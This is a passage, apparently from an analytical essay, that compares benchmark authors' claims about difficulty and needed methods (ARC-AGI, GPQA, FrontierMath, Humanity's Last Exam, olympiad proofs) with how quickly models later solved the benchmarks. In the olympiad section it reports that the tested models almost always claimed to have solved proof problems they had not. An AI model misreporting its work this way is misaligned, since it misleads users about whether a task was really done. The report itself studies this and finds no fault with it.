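The contest winners and the commercial models were tested on different hidden puzzles, so small differences between their scores mean little. The 2026 scores for commercial models come from ARC Prize's running table, *Results*.

NVARC, a team from Nvidia, won in 2025 with a model of only 4 billion parameters. The team generated large numbers of practice puzzles, trained the model on them, and used an improved version of the previous year's test-time training. The company Poetiq raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 31% to 54% without changing the model. Poetiq's software has the model write code for each puzzle, runs the code, fixes errors and combines several attempts, according to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization*.

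After the 2025 contest, the ARC Prize website carried the line "New ideas still needed." The foundation was more careful in its fuller analysis, dated 5 December 2025. For puzzles in this format, it thought the gap in accuracy was "primarily bottlenecked by engineering", while the gap in efficiency was still "bottlenecked by science and ideas".

The first half of that forecast was accurate, as commercial models passed 85% within about six months. The second half is harder to judge. Contest entries have to run offline on limited hardware, so they are a reasonable test of efficiency, and on 4 December 2026 the foundation announced that four teams had passed 85%. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that Yi-Chia Chen, who competed as Fields Model, won with 91.25%. EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) gives the same score and attributes it to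 the hidden part of the test.

The result shows that the efficiency gap closed within a year but not what closed it, because neither report describes how Chen's system works. Faisal credits the year's overall gains to symbolic reasoning and test-time adaptation. The leading entries of 2024 and 2025 had already relied on test-time adaptation, which hints that the winners refined a known approach. The contest requires winners to release their solutions, so Chen's published code should show what closed the gap.

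### The colours in Gemini's reasoning

Commercial scores may also have risen because the models had encountered ARC in training. The foundation gives models each grid as a table of integers from 0 to 9, and its prompt mentions neither ARC nor colours. Yet while solving a puzzle, Gemini 3 Deep Think referred in its written reasoning to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", the colours that the benchmark's own displays use for these numbers. The model must have learned this convention in training and recognised the type of puzzle from the format alone.

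*ARC-AGI-3* suggests how this could happen without the model having seen the hidden puzzles. A developer could have a model generate new puzzles, solve them, check the solutions, and train on the reasoning that worked. After millions of rounds, a hidden puzzle is likely to resemble something the model has practised on. NVARC openly used a version of this method. The ARC Prize Foundation believes that something similar, deliberate or not, has helped commercial models, but admits that it doesn't know how much.

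The colour evidence is good evidence that models were exposed to ARC, but it only weakly supports the claim that exposure explains their scores. Thousands of ARC puzzles and discussions are public, so any model trained on the web would have seen the colour convention. If heavy practice does explain much of the improvement, the foundation's claims are weaker. A high score would be less reliable evidence that a model can handle unfamiliar problems, which is what the benchmark was built to detect. Progress on ARC-AGI-2 would also have come largely from known training methods applied to new data, which counts against the claim that it needed new ideas.

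### The games of ARC-AGI-3

The third version replaced the grid puzzles with games. In its December 2025 analysis, before the launch, the foundation wrote of the new format, "we think it will require new ideas". ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) said the games pointed to the gap between AI that follows instructions and AI that can "genuinely explore, learn, and adapt in unfamiliar situations".

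A player sees a 64×64 grid in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody tells the player what the goal is or what the keys do. The screen changes only after the player acts, so quick reactions don't help. Each game has several levels. The first is an easy introduction, and later ones combine what the player has learned. A studio of game designers made 135 of these games, 25 public and 110 hidden. They avoided letters, numbers and familiar symbols, and rejected levels that random play solved more than once in 10,000 tries.

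ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* links the scoring to Chollet's definition of intelligence. Instead of asking only whether a player wins, it counts how many actions the player needs, including those spent on finding out how the game works. For a level that takes an AI system $a$ actions and has a human baseline of $h$, the original score was

$$S = \min\left(1, \frac{h}{a}\right)^2.$$

Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1 and the last a weight of 5. Suppose a system clears the first two levels with twice as many actions as a human and then gets stuck. It earns 25% on each of those levels and $(1 \times 0.25 + 2 \times 0.25)/15$, or 5%, on the whole game. A score under 1% therefore means that a system rarely got past the first level with close to human efficiency.

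The announcement reported scores of 100% for humans and 0.26% for frontier AI. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives 0.51% for the best model at launch. Both figures are probably right under different rules. The 0.26% was GPT-5.4's score under the original formula, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.37%. On 14 April 2026, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026), the foundation changed the human baseline from the second-best player to the median player on each level, which makes $h$ larger and raises every score below the cap. The 0.51% looks like a launch score recalculated under the new rule, so it is the better figure to compare with later results.

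The 100% human score is misleading in the same way as before. It means that at least two people finished each game, not that people usually do. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists 342 attempts at the 25 public games, and players finished the game in only 145 (42%) of them. All ten players who tried one game finished it, but only 2 of 14 finished another. OpenAI later estimated from the same records that the average tester would score 48%.

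The difficulty claim was sound for the models and test conditions at launch. In *momom2's Shortform*, a forum user called the contrast between 100% for humans and under 1% for models "basically p-hacking", meaning choosing an analysis to get a striking result. The complaint about the human figure is justified, and squaring the ratio does make mediocre play look worse. But a gap between 48% and 0.5% would have been nearly as striking, so the foundation had no need to exaggerate it.

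### From under 1% to 100%

In May 2026 the best models still scored under 1%. ARC Prize reviewed 160 recorded games by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 to find out why. *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes three common failures. The models noticed what a key did but didn't work out why it mattered. They mistook the games for familiar ones such as Tetris or Breakout. They also sometimes won a level by luck, then carried a wrong theory into the next. In one game, Opus wrongly concluded that clicking teleported its character. This theory happened to work on the first level, but the model never recovered on the second.

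The foundation concluded that the games required "something closer to real intelligence". Two months later, OpenAI found a simpler cause for a large part of the difficulty. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8% on the hidden games in July, which puzzled its developers because the model had proved open conjectures in mathematics and finished a Pokémon game. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traces the problem to the official harness, which did two things to the model's memory:

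- It deleted the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and short notes, but not the thinking behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn.
- It dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. A single frame has 4,096 cells, so the record had room for only about 40 frames.

OpenAI changed both settings to match its own products. The model kept its reasoning between moves, and when the record grew too long, the system summarised it (OpenAI calls this compaction) instead of cutting it off. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI had an obvious interest in this result, and because it changed both settings at once, the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed. It does show that the official score had understated what the model could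 do.

Other groups changed more than the settings. Zeng and colleagues had models write the rules of each game as a program, test the program against what happened next, and use it to plan. With this harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games, so one model had scored 13%, 38% and 95% on the same 25 games. The last score is somewhat inflated because Zeng and colleagues reran games that scored below 80 at a higher reasoning setting and kept the better result, and they could study the public games while they worked. NVIDIA (2026) reported that its agent system raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30% to 100%.

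Then newer models did well on the hidden games. On 2 September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with OpenAI's settings, as ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports. Other developers' models soon followed:

| Model | Standard harness | With the provider's own settings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
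| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

Even the ranking depends on the harness. Claude Fable 5.2 leads in the standard one, while GPT-6.2 Astra leads with the providers' settings.

### The case for a standard harness

The foundation had good reasons for using a plain harness. It wanted to test all models in the same way and to measure the model, not the ingenuity of whoever built the software around it. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that a future AGI won't need "task-specific external handholding", just as people arrive at the testing centre with no preparation.

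The foundation also had evidence. Researchers had built harnesses while looking at three public games, and the foundation tested them on the rest. In a variant of one game, a harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1%. In another game, Opus scored 0.0% with or without the harness. A harness that contains its designers' knowledge of particular games evidently does not always help with others.

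That is a strong argument against custom harnesses, but it doesn't apply to OpenAI's two settings, which the company had built for its general products. Chollet accepted this distinction in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He ruled out harnesses "custom-made to solve the benchmark" but allowed general settings "available to all API users" if testers report the settings and the cost. The foundation now publishes both kinds of score.

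The providers' settings also make the comparison with people fairer. A person remembers the plan behind their last move, but the standard harness removed that memory from the model. The foundation had written that neither humans nor AI had an informational advantage, but this was true only of the information they were given about the games.

The standard harness still tests a useful ability, note-taking. Its instructions tell the model that its whole reply will carry over to the next turn, so a model can write down whatever it needs to remember. Astra did this well, using its own compact notation for objects, controls and plans. But note-taking isn't one of the four abilities the benchmark is said to test, which are exploration, modelling, goal-setting and planning.

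The scores at different levels of reasoning effort fit this account. In the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% at maximum effort and 17.5% at low effort, but 35.2% with private reasoning turned off. Perhaps a model that can't reason privately does more of its reasoning in the visible reply, which the harness keeps. With OpenAI's settings, Astra scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at every level of effort, so it needed little extra effort to win the games once it could remember what it had already worked out.

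### What became of the predictions

Before launch, the foundation had a more specific expectation, that action efficiency would remain "a dividing line between humans and AI". It thought an AI system might win a game, but only after exploring much more than a person needs to. The ARC Prize itself reports that this was wrong for the best models. With OpenAI's settings at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Once such a model understands a game, it usually plays about as efficiently as people do.

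The 99.9% run cost about $19,000 for 55 games, or roughly $340 a game, while human testers cost about $13 for each game they attempted. Chollet's formula counts experience rather than money, so by his definition the number of actions is a more relevant measure of efficiency.

The claim that ARC-AGI-3 would require new ideas is harder to settle, but most of the evidence is against it. In November 2025, weeks before the claim, OpenAI released a coding model trained to use compaction. Researchers had published an agent in 2024 that learns a game's rules by writing them as code, two years before Zeng and colleagues took a similar approach. Neither method counts as a new idea under a rule that excludes new combinations of published methods.

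The open-source contest offers similar evidence. Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 track with 72.56%. Its mid-year entry, which the ARC Prize (2026) describes, used an open model with 27 billion parameters that wrote and ran Python code as it played. The team credited its gains to better base models and the ability to see images, and found that hand-made tools made the model perform worse. The final entry may have worked differently, but nothing in the earlier one required a new idea.

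GPT-6 Astra is a less certain case, because we can't tell from its scores whether OpenAI used a new training method. But Google and Anthropic models also passed 97% within ten weeks. It is more likely that the three companies improved methods they already shared than that each made its own breakthrough at about the same time.

Each benchmark has also lasted less time than the one before. ARC-AGI-1 lasted five years before a system passed 85%. ARC-AGI-2 lasted at most 15 months, and ARC-AGI-3 lasted a little over five months if the providers' settings count.

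The foundation says it never presented a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 as proof of AGI, and that the games are too closed and predictable to represent the real world. That is reasonable, but it makes the larger claim, that new ideas are needed, hard to test. *ARC-AGI-3* says the series measures the gap between AI and human-level intelligence, and calls that gap "definitionally a moving target". Chollet thinks AGI will have arrived when nobody can create tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. Whenever a model passes one version, the foundation can move that larger claim to the next. The foundation is now developing ARC-AGI-4 for early 2027, and Faisal reports that its tasks will require new ideas from the AI system itself.

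## Claims about questions written by experts

Chollet looked for tasks that ordinary people find easy and machines find hard. Other benchmark authors asked specialists to write the hardest questions they could, and they usually show that the questions are hard by testing people. If a physicist can't answer a chemist's question after half an hour with a search engine, the question is hard for physicists. This is much weaker evidence that the question is hard for language models, which were trained on a great deal of text about both subjects.

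Most statements that came with these tests are about how hard the tests are or how long they would stay hard, but readers have often taken them as claims about what methods the tests require.

### GPQA and the meaning of "Google-proof"

GPQA (2023) consists of 448 multiple-choice questions written by specialists in biology, physics and chemistry. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) summarises how people did on them. Experts who had or were pursuing a doctorate in the relevant field got 65% right, or 74% after discounting questions they later recognised as flawed. Skilled people from outside the field got only 34%, despite having full web access and spending over 30 minutes per question on average. This is why the questions are called "Google-proof". Random guessing would score 25%, and GPT-4 scored 39%.

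"Google-proof" describes how hard the questions are for people who have a search engine but little background in the subject. To turn this into a claim about scaling, a reader has to assume both that the questions demand deep reasoning, since searching doesn't help, and that models which learn from text can't reason in this way.

The first of these steps has become part of how people describe the test. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* refers to "problems demanding deep, multi-step scientific reasoning", and the evaluation company Vals AI writes on its results page, *GPQA Diamond*, that the questions "require deep reasoning". The human scores don't establish that requirement. Suppose a question asks what forms when a chemist treats a compound with two reagents in turn. A physicist has to learn what the names mean and which of many textbook rules applies, and half an hour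 is too short for that, however well she reasons. For a model trained on chemistry textbooks, the names and rules were already in the training data. The 31-point gap between experts and outsiders shows how much years of study help a person, and pretraining can supply a good part of what those years teach.

Researchers mostly report scores on GPQA Diamond, the questions that two independent experts both answered correctly and most outsiders got wrong. *VeRA* (2026) tested 16 models from 2025 on these questions and found an average score of 79.3%, with the best model, Gemini 3 Pro, scoring 86.7%. Vals AI lists 95.45% for a Gemini model from February 2026 and has stopped running the test on new models because scores have saturated. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported 96.0% for that model. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (May 2026) had already treated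 GPQA as a prime example of a benchmark that showed "remarkable staying power", lasting about two and a half years, but is now saturated.

These scores appear to be sound. When Epoch AI compared the GPQA scores that developers reported between 2023 and 2025 with its own runs, most agreed closely. Contamination is harder to rule out. *VeRA* generated 871 variants of the Diamond questions, and the 16 models averaged 79.4% on them, almost exactly their score on the originals. This suggests that the models had not just memorised the wording, but the evidence is weak because language models also checked the variants' answers, and *VeRA* itself declines to use the comparison as a test of familiarity.

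Scores near 96% also suggest that Diamond's answer key contains few errors, unless models have learned the errors too. Part of the reason is that Rein and colleagues, who built GPQA, limited the subset to questions on which two experts agreed with the key, which tends to remove faulty ones. Keeping questions because models fail them tends to increase the share of faulty ones.

A task's difficulty for people can also mislead in the other direction, because models sometimes fail tasks that are much easier than the Diamond questions. For *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks*, Epoch AI's staff laid out and labelled the parts of an IKEA kit, then gave models the manual and asked in which step each part first appears. Top models scored around 40%, though people could apparently finish the task in well under half an hour. GPT-5.5 Pro also regularly failed one question from GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic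 problems, but people tend to get that question wrong too. These results are from May 2026, when models answered nearly every Diamond question correctly, and may not describe the newest models.

### FrontierMath and its tiers

Epoch AI released FrontierMath in late 2024. According to *Thinking Machines* (2025), more than seventy mathematicians wrote new problems for it and kept them unpublished so that models could not train on them. The base set has three tiers, from undergraduate problems to ones suited to an advanced graduate student. In 2025 Epoch AI added Tier 4, with 50 research-level problems.

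Every answer must be something a program can check, such as a very long whole number, so guessing is useless. In one public Tier 4 problem, by the number theorist Ken Ono, the solver must find a prime that satisfies several conditions, use it in a limit of two functions, and turn the result into an integer of about seventy digits. Yang-Hui He, a mathematical physicist who helped write Tier 4, writes in *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) that most mathematicians could not even parse the question. The problem is therefore hard for people in large part because they need to know several specialised vocabularies at once, which is less of an obstacle for a model.

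The best models scored under 2% at launch. He recalls a feeling that the benchmark "would be safe for years" and that machines would not pass 5%. He joined the project only in 2025, so this is a later recollection of the mood, not a record of any particular author's prediction. The statement about Tier 4 is better documented. Epoch AI wrote that its problems were harder than those of Tier 3, "with some potentially remaining unsolved by AI for decades", and *AI co-mathematician* (2026) quotes this description.

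| Date | System | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 | Version of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | Best model at launch | under 2% | | Original |
| October 2025 | GPT-5 | 29% | | Original |
| October 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | | 13% | Original |
| Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 38% | 19% | Original |
| May 2026 | AI co-mathematician, a system of several agents | | 48% | Original |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 87% | 88% | Corrected |
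| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | | 97.6% | Corrected |

The scores for Claude Fable 5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. GPT-6 Astra's 97.6% corresponds to 40 of the 41 private problems that remain in Tier 4. So the expectation that the problems would be safe for years failed within about two years on even the hardest tier, and much sooner on the others. The remark about decades is almost impossible to refute, since it said only that some problems might last that long, and one unsolved problem would satisfy it. But a reader in 2025 would still have expected the problems to last much longer than they did.

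The tiers did predict which problems earlier models would solve less often. Gemini 3 Pro scored 19% on Tier 4 and 38% on the other tiers. By June 2026, Claude Fable 5 did as well on Tier 4, whose problems take professionals weeks, as on the easier tiers. Tier 4 has 41 problems, so the standard error on Claude Fable 5's score there is about 5 points. That could hide a modest difference, but not one as large as Gemini 3 Pro's.

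### Errors in the FrontierMath answer key

Part of the jump between May and June 2026 came from corrections to the problems rather than from changes in the models. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reports that an AI-assisted review in May flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* gives a final count of 42%, with 135 problems corrected and 12 removed in the update of 12 June. At launch, Epoch AI had estimated that 7% were faulty.

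Such an error lowered scores on one public problem. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that the problem's wording contained a mistake and that several models had correctly answered it as written. They got no credit because the answer key was for the problem the author had meant to pose.

The errors also change the meaning of Epoch AI's most careful study of what models could not do, *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025). Epoch AI ran GPT-5 on the 290 private problems of Tiers 1–3 32 times. One run solved 29% of the problems on average, and all 32 together solved 46%. Each doubling of the number of runs added less than the one before:

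| Runs | Problems solved at least once | Gain from the last doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | |
| 2 | 35% | 5.4 points |
| 4 | 39% | 4.5 points |
| 8 | 43% | 3.3 points |
| 16 | 45% | 2.1 points |
| 32 | 46% | 1.5 points |

By extending this pattern, Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 would never solve more than 50% of the problems. As a check, it picked ten unsolved problems, tried each 100 more times, and solved none. Across all the runs it had on record, models had solved 57% of the problems at least once, and it thought more runs would raise this to at most 70%. Allowing for errors in 10% of the problems, it concluded that about 20% were probably beyond the models available at the time.

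This is far better evidence than the time an expert needs, because it measures the models themselves. But if about a third of the problems were broken, they could account for all of the 30% that no model seemed able to solve. Repeated runs can't distinguish a problem that is too hard from one with a wrong answer key, since a capable model would be marked wrong every time on both.

For the same reason, scores on the two versions shouldn't be compared directly. Heidelberg Laureate Forum's *Why We Are Running Out of Mathematics-Based AI Reasoning Benchmarks* gives the best result before the correction as 50%, by GPT-5.4 Pro. If a third of the problems were unsound and the model got none of those right, it had solved about 75% of the rest, and the later rise to 87% was a gain of about 12 points rather than 37.

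### OpenAI's access to the problems

OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it. This became public only after OpenAI reported that o3 scored about 25%, when the best rival models were still below 2%. *Thinking Machines* reports that critics suspected contamination and complained that contributors had not known about OpenAI's role.

There is some reason to doubt that early score even without contamination. OpenAI ran the test itself, and Epoch AI lists several reasons why its own results for OpenAI's models might differ. OpenAI may have used a stronger harness or more test-time compute, and it used an earlier set of 180 problems instead of the later 290. Epoch AI's own settings also affect scores, since GPT-5's rose from 25% to 29% when Epoch AI gave it ten times as many tokens.

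Later results make it unlikely that OpenAI's access to problems explains much. OpenAI holds 28 of the 48 private problems in the original Tier 4. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, which reports GPT-5 Pro's 13%, also reports that five of the eight solved problems were among the 20 that OpenAI does not hold. If access had helped, most of the solved problems should have come from the other 28. Eight problems is a small sample, but Claude Fable 5's result is stronger evidence. Its maker, Anthropic, has no such access, and the model led OpenAI's GPT-5.5 by 13 points on Tier 4.

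### Problems that nobody has solved

Specialists can hardly write harder questions with known answers, so Epoch AI has moved on to open problems in mathematics. The people who proposed and refereed the problems graded them in advance by how important a solution would be. According to He, AI had solved ten of the 49 problems by autumn 2026, five alone and five with people.

| Grade | Solved | Share |
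|---|---|---|
| Moderately interesting | 6 of 22 | 27% |
| Solid result | 2 of 18 | 11% |
| Major advance | 1 of 6 | 17% |
| Breakthrough | 1 of 3 | 33% |

The experts' grades did not usefully indicate which problems would be solved first. However, the grades measure importance rather than difficulty, and the numbers are small.

He infers from the Tier 4 scores that AI can now solve the generic, well-defined research problem 90% of the time, but his own table of open problems gives reason for more caution. Mathematicians wrote the Tier 4 problems with known answers and in a form that a program can check, but real research problems often have neither. The open problems, however, are unusually hard, because people had already tried and failed to solve them. The success rate for ordinary research presumably lies between the rates for Tier 4 and the open problems.

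### Humanity's Last Exam

In January 2025 the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI published a test called *Humanity's Last Exam*. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected questions from specialists in many subjects and kept only those that leading models failed. Human reviewers then cut about 13,000 questions to 3,000 for the first release, and the current version has 2,500.

The best model tested at launch, o1, scored 8.3%. The score was bound to be low, as HellaSwag's first scores were, because both benchmarks selected questions that models got wrong. In Scale AI's announcement, its research director called the exam possibly "the ultimate test", but the paper said it was "plausible" that models could exceed 50% by the end of 2025.

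Unlike the predictions authors usually make, this one was that a task would soon stop being hard. Dan Hendrycks, one of the senior authors, had been very doubtful about MATH in 2021. Four years later, he and his colleagues expected models to go from 8% to 50% in less than twelve months.

The forecast of a 50% score was too optimistic by a few months. In December 2025, R&D World gave 41.0%, by Gemini 3 Deep Think, as the highest published score without tools, so models had made about 78% of the predicted gain by the deadline. By 12 February 2026 the top score was 48.4%, according to Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam*. The forecast did not specify whether a model could use search or run code, either of which tends to raise scores. It also described 50% as "plausible" rather than "likely", so the miss doesn't refute it.

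Progress then slowed. Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark* puts Claude Opus 5.5 first with 61.4%, and OpenAI lists 65.0% for Claude Fable 5.1 with tools. These scores are much lower than those on GPQA or FrontierMath. Some of the questions that models still miss are surely hard, but the answer key may be wrong for many of them.

Phan and colleagues themselves found that experts disagreed with the answer key on 15.4% of questions, and on about 18% in biology, chemistry and health. FutureHouse, a research organisation, used AI tools and human reviewers to compare answers with the published literature, and judged about 29% of the biology and chemistry answers wrong or misleading. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, the exam's reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to verify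 the answer completely.

If the answer key is wrong on 15.4% of questions, a perfect system would score around 85%, and a model that scored 61.4% would have answered about 73% of the other questions correctly. The true figure depends on whether the disputed answers are wrong, since experts can be mistaken too. The gap between 61% and 100% is therefore not a reliable measure of what models still lack.

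### Olympiad proofs

The tests described so far grade only a final answer. In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) tested whether models could write complete proofs. They gave each model four attempts at each of the six problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, within hours of the problems' release, so the problems could not have been in the models' training data. Two former olympiad contestants or team candidates graded each solution out of seven points, for a maximum of 42 across the six problems.

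None of the first models they graded scored above 2.0 points, or about 5%, and o3-mini, which did well in contests with numerical answers, scored 0.9. The models also almost always claimed to have solved the problem, whereas human contestants usually know when they have not.

The graders traced some failures to the way developers train these models. Reinforcement learning had rewarded the models for putting a final answer in a box, so they tried to box an answer even when the problem asked for a proof. On one problem, the model QwQ correctly worked out that every even number satisfies the condition, then gave only the number 2 as its answer. Models also checked a pattern on small cases and asserted that it always holds, which often gives the right numerical answer but does not prove the claim.

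Petrov and colleagues concluded that existing training methods "may currently be insufficient" for such precise work. They named GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which the model tries a problem several times and learns from how the attempts compare. In their final sentence, they say that "substantial advances will be necessary" to reach the level required at olympiads.

Four months later, a Google DeepMind system scored 35 of 42 points (83%) at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. The contest's official judges graded the AI solutions by the same criteria as the human ones, according to *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks*. The problems were different from those in *Proof or Bluff?*, but the two contests ask for the same kind of proof, and the difference between 5% and 83% is too large for the choice of problems to explain.

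*Proof or Bluff?* itself showed signs of this, because Petrov and colleagues added newer models to their results before publishing the final version. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 10.3 points, and a May 2025 update of DeepSeek-R1 scored 12.6, up from the original's 2.0. The best score had already risen from about 5% to 30% while the paper still called for substantial advances.

Their diagnosis also suggested a remedy that was at least partly known. If models fail because developers reward final answers, developers can reward proofs instead. DeepMind had done this with AlphaProof, using proofs written in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step. AlphaProof helped DeepMind reach a silver-medal score at the 2024 Olympiad. But proofs in ordinary language need a different kind of grader. Petrov and colleagues tried three models as graders, and two gave far too much credit, in the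 worst case about 22 times the human score. The lack of a reliable automatic grader for written proofs was still an obstacle in the spring of 2025.

The claim is empty if any large gain in score counts as a substantial advance. If a substantial advance means new methods, the gold medal alone cannot show whether the claim was right. The medal does refute the impression that olympiad proofs were a distant goal, which the paper encouraged by calling models "still far from capable" of them.

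### Forecasts with dates

Some of the people behind these tests gave a date, and others said only how hard the questions were.

| Statement | Made | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Phan and colleagues: 50% on Humanity's Last Exam plausible by the end of 2025 | January 2025 | 41.0% without tools in December 2025 |
| Epoch AI: 70% on FrontierMath Tiers 1–3 in the first half of 2026 | 2025 | 87% on the corrected version in June 2026 |
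| FrontierMath team: saturation within a year or two | Early 2026 | 97.6% on Tier 4 in September 2026 |
| Mood at FrontierMath's launch: safe for years, no more than 5% | Late 2024 | 10% to 25% within months |
| Epoch AI: some Tier 4 problems may last decades | 2025 | At most one of 41 private problems left by September 2026 |
| Petrov and colleagues: substantial advances needed for olympiad proofs | 2025 | Gold-medal score in July 2025 |

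The forecasts with dates were months too early or too late, while the statements about difficulty led readers to expect a wait of years or decades. Epoch AI produced examples of both kinds, so differences in how well organisations understand AI don't fully explain the gap. Epoch AI based its description of the Tier 4 problems on what they demand of a mathematician, and its 70% projection on how fast scores had been rising.

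A forecast from 2020 fits the same pattern. The computer scientist Christian Szegedy noted that machines had overtaken people at chess in the 1990s and at Go in the 2010s, and suggested that they would do the same at proving theorems by 2030. He recalls that colleagues took this for a joke because it rested on two data points, and he says it now looks too cautious. Two points are a poor basis for a forecast, and Szegedy may have been lucky, but his colleagues relied on their sense of how hard mathematics is, which turned out to be a worse guide.

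This comparison favours the people who gave dates. They expected fast progress and made most of their forecasts in 2025 and 2026, when progress was fast, so almost any forecast of fast progress would have done well. The figure of $10^{35}$ parameters for MATH also came from extending a trend, but that trend followed a single method, whereas the later forecasters looked at the best score from any developer using any method. Those best scores already reflect new training methods, better harnesses and larger budgets, so a forecaster who extends their trend doesn't have to guess which of these will solve the test.

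## What changed between the claims and the solutions

Anyone judging a claim that a task needs new ideas, or that scaling is enough, has to know what raised the top scores, though a forecaster can extend the trend in those scores without knowing this.

### The cases compared

The table covers benchmarks that came with a claim about method, or that someone later used to support one. It omits WinoGrande, MMLU, GPQA, FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam because their authors mainly made claims about difficulty, duration, required abilities or the amount of training data. Where authors made only one of the two claims, the table gives the verdict the other would have received. A question mark means the verdict depends on an uncertain account of what changed.

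| Benchmark and date of claim | Solved | Main change | Scaling claim, narrow | Scaling claim, wide | New-ideas claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winograd schemas, 2012 | 2019 | Later general method, plus practice problems | Open | Refuted | Supported |
| SCAN, longer commands, 2017 | 2022 | Later general method, plus a tailored prompt | Open | Refuted? | Supported? |
| AI2 Reasoning Challenge, 2018 | By 2024 | Later general method, plus a new answer format | Open | Refuted | Supported |
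| SuperGLUE, 2019 | December 2020 | Same method, larger; new parts for the last point | Refuted for most of the gap | Refuted | Refuted for most of the gap |
| HellaSwag, 2019 | 2023? | Larger models, plus unpublished changes | Open | Refuted? | Open |
| ARC-AGI-1, 2019 | December 2024 | Later general method | Supported | Refuted | Supported |
| LAMBADA, 2020 | Large gain in May 2020 | Same method, larger; new prompt | Refuted | Refuted | Refuted |
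| MATH, large strides, 2021 | June 2022 | Known methods on new data | Supported | Refuted | Refuted |
| MATH, strong performance, 2021 | September 2024 | Later general methods | Supported | Refuted | Supported? |
| BIG-Bench Hard, 2022 | By 2023 | Prompt already in print | Open | Refuted | Refuted |
| PlanBench, renamed blocks, 2022 | Partly, in 2024 | Later general method | Supported | Refuted? | Supported? |
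| Olympiad proofs, 2025 | July 2025 | Unpublished training | Open | Refuted? | Supported? |
| ARC-AGI-2, 2025 | By June 2026 | Unknown for the best models | Open | Refuted? | Open |
| ARC-AGI-3, 2025 | September 2026 | Harness settings and newer models | Open | Refuted? | Refuted? |

The wide column is nearly useless because almost every method that worked counts as scaling on that reading. A benchmark could support a wide scaling claim only if all such methods failed on it and something else, such as a hand-written algorithm, then solved it. PlanBench comes closest, because a conventional planning program could always solve its problems.

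Many verdicts in the narrow column are open because companies rarely pay to scale up a method they have already replaced. The verdicts on new ideas are missing because companies often don't publish how they trained their best models. Outside analysts can fill some of these gaps. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same pretrained model, GPT-4o. If so, o1's 34-point lead over GPT-4o on MATH came from what OpenAI did after pretraining. For olympiad proofs, Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* mentions that OpenAI developed general techniques for tasks whose answers are hard to check. That suggests a new method, but the gold-medal system in the table came from Google DeepMind, which may have worked differently.

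### Splitting the credit between size and prompt

The best way to divide credit is to change one thing at a time. *Text and Patterns* (2022) reports results for two sizes of PaLM on a task about working out dates, with and without chain of thought:

| Parameters | Direct answer | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| 62 billion | 31.6% | 45.2% |
| 540 billion | 49.0% | 65.3% |

The score rises by 33.7 points from the top left to the bottom right. If we enlarge the model first, that adds 17.4 points and changing the prompt then adds 16.3. If we change the prompt first, that adds 13.6 points and enlarging the model then adds 20.1. Neither order gives a more correct split, because the prompt change adds 2.7 points more on the larger model, and that extra gain comes from making both changes.

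Most benchmark histories include results for an old model that answered directly and a new one that reasoned at length, but not for the old model reasoning at length or the new one answering directly. Readers therefore can't tell whether the new model or the added reasoning mattered more. Researchers can sometimes recover part of the answer with an ablation, in which they remove one component from a finished system and measure how far the score falls.

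### BIG-Bench Hard on the same models

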